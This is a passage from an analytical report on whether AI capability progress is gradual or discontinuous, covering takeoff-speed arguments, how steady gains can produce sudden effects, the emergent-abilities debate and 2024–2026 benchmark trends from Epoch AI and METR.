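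The lists show that finding counterexamples is not the main reason AI did well, even though a single exception refutes a general statement and a computer can search for exceptions quickly. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in OpenAI's release at 21%. Spending alone does not explain the results either. They estimate that a typical result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, though one of the greatest, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, probably took far more.

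So there was a discontinuity in the solving of famous mathematical problems, but that doesn't imply one in AI capability as a whole, which includes many tasks where the earlier trend was much faster or the recent gains were much smaller. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 in other measures.

### Measuring by economic growth

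An older dispute about sudden progress concerns "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. These classes don't specify when a takeoff begins or ends. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a sharper test based on the world economy, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

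Even "slow" growth here is fast by normal standards. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. AI Impacts applied a general version of the test to history, looking for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another before that. Every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, was gradual in Christiano's sense.

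A continuous change can still be frighteningly fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that Christiano's test can also count a takeoff as fast when AI's output grows at a constant rate. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output, and that output quadruples every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Starting from 100, total output rises to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. It more than doubles in the fourth year, after growing by only about 64% in the four years before, so the takeoff counts as fast. For most of the period, AI was too small a part of the economy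 to add much to total growth.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because of incentives. Before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one, and companies will invest in it and sell it because it would be very valuable. On this view, each generation changes the economy before the next arrives, so the world will already be very different by the time the most powerful systems appear.

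Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, accepts that a powerful AI will be preceded by a slightly worse one, but denies that the earlier system's effect must be only slightly smaller. He points out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the biological machinery of a human brain but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano replies that AI developers are trying to make their systems useful and will pick up any useful general ability as early as they can, whereas evolution did not select for the ability to build rockets. Yudkowsky answers that what evolution selected for does not matter, because the human case shows that a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability, and developers may come across such a change as suddenly as it arose in evolution.

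Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree in a similar way about AI that improves itself. Christiano expects systems that are mediocre at it to come well before systems that are good at it. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission causes 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies out. If it causes 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold in ten thousand generations. An almost critical reactor comes before a critical one, but perhaps by only an hour. Christiano's argument holds only if the gap between mediocre and good systems lasts years, and showing that a gap exists doesn't establish its length.

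Yudkowsky also doubts that the economy would give much warning. Regulation and habit slow the spread of any new technology, so he expects world output to stay near its usual trend until AI is powerful enough to get round those obstacles, and then to depart from that trend abruptly. Christiano could reply that companies have a strong motive to get round them much earlier, because they stand to gain more with each improvement in AI.

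The historical record favours Christiano's view as a default, since large jumps are rare and the economy has not had one for five thousand years. The mathematics of 2026 gives some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. There was a clear precursor in July 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But models at that level made very little progress on the list of famous problems, and about a year later their successors were clearing it. Christiano's own test remains undecided because world output has not yet doubled over four years or over one. If he is right, defence planners should see several years of extraordinary economic growth before the most powerful systems arrive, but if Yudkowsky is right, ordinary growth figures are no evidence that they have time.

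## How gradual improvement can cause sudden change

A sceptic can accept every benchmark result of the past few years and still deny that AI has reached a break of any kind. The argument goes like this:

1. Each new model was a little better than the last, by roughly the amount the trend predicted.
2. Small, predictable gains do not add up to a break, however many there are.
3. So there has been no discontinuity.

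Rylan Schaeffer, a Stanford computer scientist, expressed a similar doubt about language models. He told the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, that bigger models do better but that he saw no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

Benchmark data are needed to tell whether each model landed on the trend. AI's success at solving famous mathematical problems jumped in 2026, but that is a single measure.

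Small gains can't add up to a break in the measure itself if they are also predictable. If an index rises 14 points a year and every model falls on that trend line, the index can't end up far above it. But if models that are each two points better than the last start to arrive every month instead of every two months, the index breaks from its trend even though no single model stands out.

Steady gains in AI capability can cause a break in effects, which is a sudden change in outcomes such as who wins a game, who gets hired or whether an attack succeeds. This can happen when the outcome depends on passing a threshold set by something else, such as a rival's skill or a worker's wage. The step that passes the threshold may be no larger than the hundred before it, so nobody would find it by looking for a big step.

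Philosophers have long discussed a related puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing grain after grain eventually does. Most people conclude that "heap" has a blurred boundary, and few conclude that a heap is the same as a single grain. Small changes can likewise add up to a difference in kind, even if no single change makes that difference. With AI the boundary is often sharper, and in at least four situations its sharpness can be estimated.

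### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it finishes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 100-step task | Task length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | About 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | About 693 steps |

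A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps goes from usually failing a 100-step task to usually completing it. On a benchmark that tests single steps, the same improvement looks like a small gain near the maximum score.

The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, in which H is the task length a model completes with success rate s:

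H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues then tested execution alone, without requiring planning or knowledge. They gave models a list of common words with a number for each, and had them look up one word at a time and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost perfect on the first step, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem. When models had to do many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and the next best model 432. By the formula, a model can complete five times as many steps if its error rate per step is one-fifth as high, a difference that a test of single steps could easily miss.

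The same arithmetic shows roughly how sudden the change is. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. For success on a fixed task to rise from 10% to 90%, that chance has to fall about 22-fold, which takes about four and a half halvings. The research organisation METR had found that the length of task agents could complete doubled every seven months. At that pace, the change takes a little over two and a half years, which is long enough to observe it happening but much less time than a navy needs to redesign a ship.

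Users who need high reliability have to wait longer. In Ord's model, an agent that succeeds at 40-hour tasks half the time succeeds 99% of the time only at tasks of about 35 minutes, and agents reach 99% success at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%.

Later work casts doubt on the constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later view that the rate declines as a task goes on, but shows that METR's type of data can't establish this either. If some tasks are harder than others, the overall failure rate can look as if it declines even when it is constant within every task. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models and found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same early steps. So the table is only a rough guide to real tasks, where steps can get harder as a job gets longer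 and a good agent can sometimes correct its mistakes.

### The price at which AI undercuts people

A buyer who cares only about cost will switch to AI once an acceptable result from it costs less than one from a person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this boundary the automation frontier and adds that somebody must also be able to check the output affordably. A simple version of the calculation is:

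cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose a person charges $200 for a job, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $30. At a success rate of 20%, an accepted AI result costs $250 on average, so the person keeps the work. If the success rate rises to 30%, that cost falls to about $167 and the work goes to the AI. This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a cheaper run can raise the total cost if it causes more rework.

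Failed attempts can account for most of the cost of using AI agents. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, between 83% and 99% of the spending on each model went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, cost an average of $101 to run on the tasks it solved, but $838 per solved task when the unsolved ones are included. The equivalent total for the cheapest model, Hunyuan hy4, was $19, though a model can also look cheap because it solves only the easier tasks.

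Prices can differ greatly between models of similar ability. On one family of tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, Astra scored 0.417 at $32.98 per task and the related GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 at $4.59. For a buyer with a limit of $10 per task, this work would have become affordable without any improvement in the best score.

The usual historical example is the horse. ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) discusses an essay's claim that engines improved for 120 years with little effect on horses, and then 90% of US horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. That decline was sudden only compared with the previous 120 years, and price was surely not its only cause.

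A firm can switch suddenly from labour to machines without a sudden gain in output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a firm switches when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person did. A worker may therefore lose a job within a week without any unusual change in the national accounts.

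Wages and tasks also vary, so different buyers reach the crossover in different years, and many abrupt switches can add up to a smooth curve. But *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that when the tasks in a job depend on each other, a firm may have reason to automate several together or none at all, which would bunch the switches together even while the quality of the machines improves smoothly.

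### The last bottleneck

If AI takes over a share a of the time a job requires, and does its part instantly, the job goes faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

Automating the work that takes up 90% of a task's time can make the task at most ten times faster, and automating 99% can make it at most a hundred times faster. This is Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers that split work between processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work with AI, where the part too new for the AI to handle sets the limit.

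Suppose AI takes over one more percentage point of a job every month, and the remaining human work determines how long the job takes. The first doubling in speed takes 50 months, but going from 98% to 99% also doubles the speed, in one month. Once AI does the whole job, human work no longer limits the speed. Someone who judged the technology by its first four years would badly underestimate the last few months.

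Real machines take time too. If AI does 99% of a job but only 20 times faster than a person, the whole job goes about 17 times faster, rather than the 100 times it would if AI's share took no time. The gains also depend on whether the steps AI can do are next to each other in the workflow, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026). This makes sense, because an agent hands over its work only once if it does ten steps in a row, but after each step if they are scattered.

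Jones and Tonetti applied the same principle to a model of the whole economy, in which every task is essential and the scarcest one, the "weak link", limits output. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once the last weak link is gone. The results are preliminary and rest on asking ChatGPT which tasks were automated in which year, a step they themselves call heroic.

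Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks such bottlenecks largely explain why economists forecast much less growth than AI researchers do. Both sides could accept the arithmetic and still disagree about when the last human tasks will be automated.

People can gain a good deal before then. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, workers who no longer have to do some tasks spend the freed time on their remaining tasks and do them better, which makes the whole product more valuable.

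Weak links matter particularly to military planners. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because damage to one link can disable the whole chain. An economy has to automate nearly every task before growth takes off, but an attacker may need AI that is superhuman at only one task to attack a bank or a power grid.

### The narrow range of human performance

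In computer chess, steady gains in capability had a sudden effect on who won. AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings of the best programs. Yet according to the essay that ArnoldIT quotes, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later, while programs gained a steady 50 rating points a year.

The standard formula for chess ratings gives the expected score of a player who is d points ahead:

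expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 90% score needs a lead of about 382 Elo points, so a reversal from 10% to 90% takes 764 points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. The essay's figures are therefore slightly inconsistent, but the reversal was still quick compared with the long period in which computers lost nearly every game.

The same formula shows why the stronger side gets little warning. If a fighter pilot wins 95% of simulated fights against software that gains on her as fast as chess engines gained on human players, she will still win about 90% after two and a half years, and she might reasonably feel safe. After ten years she will win half, and less than eight years later only 10%. The essay *step changes from steady progress* calls this the trap of calibrating to the flat part of the curve.

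The range between ordinary people and experts isn't always narrow, however. A decent club player might have a chess rating of 1,500 and a grandmaster 2,500, so a program gaining 50 points a year would need twenty years to get from one to the other. How sudden the change is depends on how wide the human range is compared with a year's progress. Language models have recently crossed that range much faster on some tests. When researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model 39%. Within about a year the best models had passed the experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that where models overtake experts, they have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to above it in one to two years. It also warns that leaked answers and weak tests inflate many benchmark scores,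 and gives more weight to contests with new problems and outside judges, such as the Mathematical Olympiad.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have already argued at length about whether smooth progress in AI hides sudden jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the argument by calling an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues listed many such cases and concluded that nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models. They took their general idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that changes of quantity can become changes of quality.

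The best-known reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attributes many of these jumps to scoring. More than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two measures that give full marks or nothing. One requires the answer to match the target exactly, so a model scores on a sum with a five-digit answer only if it gets all five digits right. Accuracy on the whole sum then rises sharply while accuracy on each digit rises smoothly.

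Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong, the jump disappeared. When they used far more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough score. They did not claim that real emergence was impossible, and Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring only exact matches could hide gradual gains. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) later found a similar pattern in longer problems. Results from smaller models correctly predicted how larger ones would do at every intermediate step, but not at the last one, which was a simple division. Accumulated errors are the likely explanation.

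Other jumps remained after the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. It still found that performance improved sharply once the models' error at predicting text fell below a certain level.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that whether a model gains a capability depends partly on chance. They made 80 copies of a small model, reset part of each at random, and trained them all on the same mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the right format, others scored almost nothing, and few fell in between. The same two groups appeared when performance was measured with a continuous score. In related experiments, the chance of success rose gradually with model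 size. A developer who trains only one model at each size might therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success had risen only slightly.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how abilities appear suddenly in small language models. These models use a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier words that matter for predicting the next one. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each training run, just as the model learned which earlier words to attend to. Copying the learned attention patterns into an earlier version of the model gave it most of the ability, which is good evidence that these patterns were mainly what it had lacked. The largest model had 410 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

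The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that scoring or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, but that some jumps are real. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) managed to predict when an ability would appear in individual training runs, but only in small models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

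Even where the jump comes entirely from the scoring, the score may measure what the user cares about. An accountant has no use for a total with four of its five digits right, and a cyberattack that gets past four of five defences has failed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that what a score means for mastery of the task matters as well as its mathematical form. A forecaster should prefer a continuous score because it shows improvement early, but someone who wants to know when a model will become useful or dangerous often needs an all-or-nothing one. In many jobs, such as drafting or translation, partial success is worth having and usefulness grows about as smoothly as ability.

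### Uneven ability

Sceptics can reply with the bottleneck arithmetic. AI's abilities are very uneven and most jobs include something it does badly, so it can beat experts on many tests while the jobs hardly change. In one comparison that Margondai and colleagues cite, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for a research-engineering task, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high. That result is old, and agents have since become much better at long tasks. Margondai and colleagues say that several human advantages shrank or vanished while they were writing.

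They expect the work left to people to be mostly judgement, by which they mean deciding what would count as success and checking whether the machine has achieved it. People are not reliably good at checking. In one study of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, while doctors scored 76% if they could consult it and 74% if they could not. In another, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. A better model may not do much to speed up a job that has to wait for human judgement, and its mistakes may be harder for the person to notice.

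Many jobs may still need people because AI lacks the same ability in each, so a single improvement could affect all of them. If each job depended on a different missing ability, AI's uneven progress would make the overall change gradual. For example, models have tended to state 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right, which is one reason people have to check their work in accounting, medicine and intelligence analysis. If a model could reliably detect its own errors, much of that checking could stop at about the same time in all three fields. A planner who hears that AI can do 90% of a staff officer's work should therefore ask what the remaining tasks have in common.

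## Whether benchmark trends have broken

AI progress broke from its earlier trend in 2024. Since then, the best models have gained about twice as many points a year on Epoch AI's index as before, and the change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models. A second break in 2026, when talk of a tipping point spread, is much less clear. Public data mostly show the pace of 2024 continuing, though one model, Claude Mythos Preview, may have exceeded it.

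### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index joins old benchmarks to new ones with a method set out by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's expected score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope measures how sharply scores rise around that point.

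Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model B scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, B's capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are two units apart. If model A scored 50% on the easy benchmark and model C scored 50% on the hard one, C must be two units more capable than A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

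The real calculation does this for all the models at once. Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The search did not use release dates, so the steady rise that appears when the results are plotted over time comes from the scores. Only differences matter in the formula, so the scale's zero and unit can be chosen freely. Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

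A single number can't capture everything about a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, probably because Anthropic puts more effort into code. The set of tests leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

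### Capability in hours of human work

METR, the research organisation whose time horizons appeared earlier, starts from people instead. It introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it. Skilled contractors attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then gets six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write in a form equivalent to this:

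chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, the model would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The contractors are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a capable new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

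METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than its estimates of how many hours they span. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

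Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on the capability index predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well, so a straight line on the index corresponds to a constant doubling time for the horizon. By their conversion, the frontier's average pace multiplied horizons by about 7.6 a year, doubling them roughly every four months. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on a chart of the index and a steepening curve on a chart of horizons in hours.

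### The change of pace in 2024

The most thorough test for a break is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
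|---|---|
| Straight line | The pace never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning and non-reasoning models each have their own level and pace |
| Line with an optional bend | The pace changes once, if the data justify it |
| Logarithmic acceleration | The pace rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | The pace rises as a power of the time elapsed |
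| Exponential | Gains themselves grow by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | Progress becomes infinite on a fixed date |

A flexible curve will always fit past data well, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, compared the curve's predictions with the next six months of results, then added another data point and repeated the test.

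Across three of the measures, the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. Developers now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, but Epoch got the same broad result when it measured progress day by day. On each measure alone, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines, so the study is strong evidence that progress sped up but weak evidence about the exact shape of the speed-up.

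WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break.

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics. In both, a computer can check the answer, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Developers have used it heavily since 2024. At about the same time, they began letting models use more computing power on each answer, so "reasoning models" refers to several changes that Epoch cannot separate. The speed-up may be much smaller in work that a computer cannot check.

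Epoch has published two other estimates of how fast ECI scores have risen. In one, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. The other gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024.

Most of the difference comes from how the lines were fitted. For the April estimate, Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so the score could bend upward but not jump. If reasoning models caused a jump, a line fitted this way has to steepen early to reach the higher level in time, which helps explain why the estimated break came five months before the first of those models. The April analysis also goes back to December 2021, while the other starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. The April estimate has wide margins, allowing a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3.1 times. Ho and colleagues, using their own version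 of the data, also put the break in April 2024 and the speed-up at 1.95 times.

When Epoch AI allowed for a jump between the older and newer trend lines, they were about 4.7 points apart in September 2024. This gap equals roughly nine months of progress at the older pace, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. The faster pace has had a larger effect than the jump. By June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, about 19 points above the older line's projection, or almost three years ahead of it.

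The newer data also suggest that the pace has stayed roughly constant since 2024. All 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 are within about 2.2 points of a straight line. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from the first of these models to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5. The second rate becomes 18 if the period starts instead with GPT-5 Pro, a weak record-holder from October 2025. This is a good reason to distrust claims of acceleration that depend on two models.

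No model beat Fable 5 on the index between 9 June and 1 September, the date of Epoch's data. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the record had stood for longer, 104 days, in the winter of 2024–25. By November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Whether the scale can be trusted

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to this whole way of arguing. Showing that progress has accelerated requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. No measure of AI capability has such a scale. If points near the top of an index are easier to gain than those lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration.

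The objection is strong against claims of gradual acceleration, because stretching the scale can turn a gradual curve into a straight line. It is weaker against claims of a sudden change of pace, because smooth stretching can't remove a sharp bend or change the ratio between the slopes immediately before and after it. But Epoch had only 17 record-setting models when it found the April bend, and with so few points a sharp bend is hard to tell from a rapid but smooth curve.

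METR's scale has an uneven stretch. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to work out how difficult tasks of each length are for a model. Difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to thirty, then climbs steadily. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

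This unevenness should have hidden the acceleration of 2024 rather than created it. If models had improved at a constant rate, their horizon would have grown more slowly after the easy stretch. Instead, it grew faster. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every eight months on the easy stretch, from 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. On the hard stretch it doubled about every four months, reaching almost five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

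### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026, and Epoch's index has no score for it. The main evidence that it jumped ahead comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart of AECI scores in several ways. The commenter prefers to read the chart as showing a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before.

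METR's own test of an early version of Mythos Preview was less striking, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so at one doubling every four months the next record should have been about 17. By this measure, Mythos Preview could have been on trend or more than six months ahead of it, since the upper end of the interval is over three times the expected figure.

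Anthropic released its next public model, Opus 4.7, in the same month, and it showed no sign of a jump. Epoch's scores for Anthropic's leading models are listed below, each with the score expected on that date from the trend for all laboratories' best reasoning models.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend for all laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 152.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 |
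| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 161.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 |

Opus 4.7, the model that came straight after Mythos Preview, did not show the same lift. A straight line through the models that successively held Anthropic's record, from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.6, would have put Opus 4.7 at about 157. It scored a point lower, well within the margin of error.

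The simplest explanation for the jump is model size. dprkay treats Mythos as a family of larger models than Opus, and larger models are usually more capable. If Anthropic moved up a size for Mythos and back down for Opus 4.7, its scores would jump above the trend and then return to it, as they seem to have done, without any change in the pace of research. A power company attacked with the larger model would still face the extra capability, whatever its cause.

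The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. The first model to succeed on such tests could then be rated too highly until others take them and the difficulty estimates stabilise. Anthropic's index may also give more weight than Epoch's to work at which Mythos excels, such as finding flaws in software.

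These explanations fit a one-time jump better than a lasting change of pace, and there is some evidence of a lasting change. METR found that progress on Anthropic's index has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Epoch's public scores also show Anthropic's best score rising faster, from about 9 points a year between February and September 2025 to about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5.

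However, much of that was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Sonnet 4.5 was 5 points behind the trend for all laboratories, and Fable 5 was half a point ahead of it. A company can double its pace by closing the gap with its rivals, even if the frontier moves no faster than before. If Anthropic keeps gaining 22 points a year now that it has caught up, the frontier will have to advance faster too.

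### The case for flattening

Ge and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. In February 2026 they proposed that AI progress is a series of S-curves, one for each technology, and that the latest was about to level off. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found that the curve had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

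They also built a more detailed model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes mostly from the size of the model and its training data, and reasoning ability from the extra training that began with OpenAI's o1 models. Each follows its own S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the formula multiplies the two, a new technology can keep total growth looking exponential after an older one has slowed. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point, after which growth stops. They dated the inflection point to November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

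The single S-curve proved wrong almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which the fit placed in June 2025. The best horizon then was about 100 minutes, so the implied ceiling was a little over three hours. METR had already put Opus 4.5 at almost five hours in December, although with a wide margin of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower bound was above the ceiling.

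The two-part model made a fairer forecast, which roughly matched METR's exponential curve until July 2026 and then flattened. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November leading models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is above both the flattened forecast and the exponential one. Cotra, who works at METR, calculated in January that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

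Ge and colleagues had warned that their forecast was fragile. They judged their curves on the same data they used to fit them, and their two-part model had more parameters than METR's. They also measured errors in untransformed time, where the few longest horizons dominate, whereas METR had fitted its curve to logarithms. METR objects to S-curves because the early part of one looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings, which is a fair description of what went wrong here.

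The general idea could still be right, because it doesn't specify how many S-curves there will be. Reasoning may improve further than two years of data suggested, or another technique may already have taken over. But a theory that allows for a new breakthrough whenever growth continues can't be disproved, so it is useful to a planner only when it includes a date, and Ge and colleagues deserve credit for giving two.

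A doubling time of 3.6 months is not good evidence of a second acceleration either. It is only 10% shorter than the four months METR found for the period since 2024, and ErnestScribbler's variations changed doubling times by nearly as much.

### Work that is hard to mark

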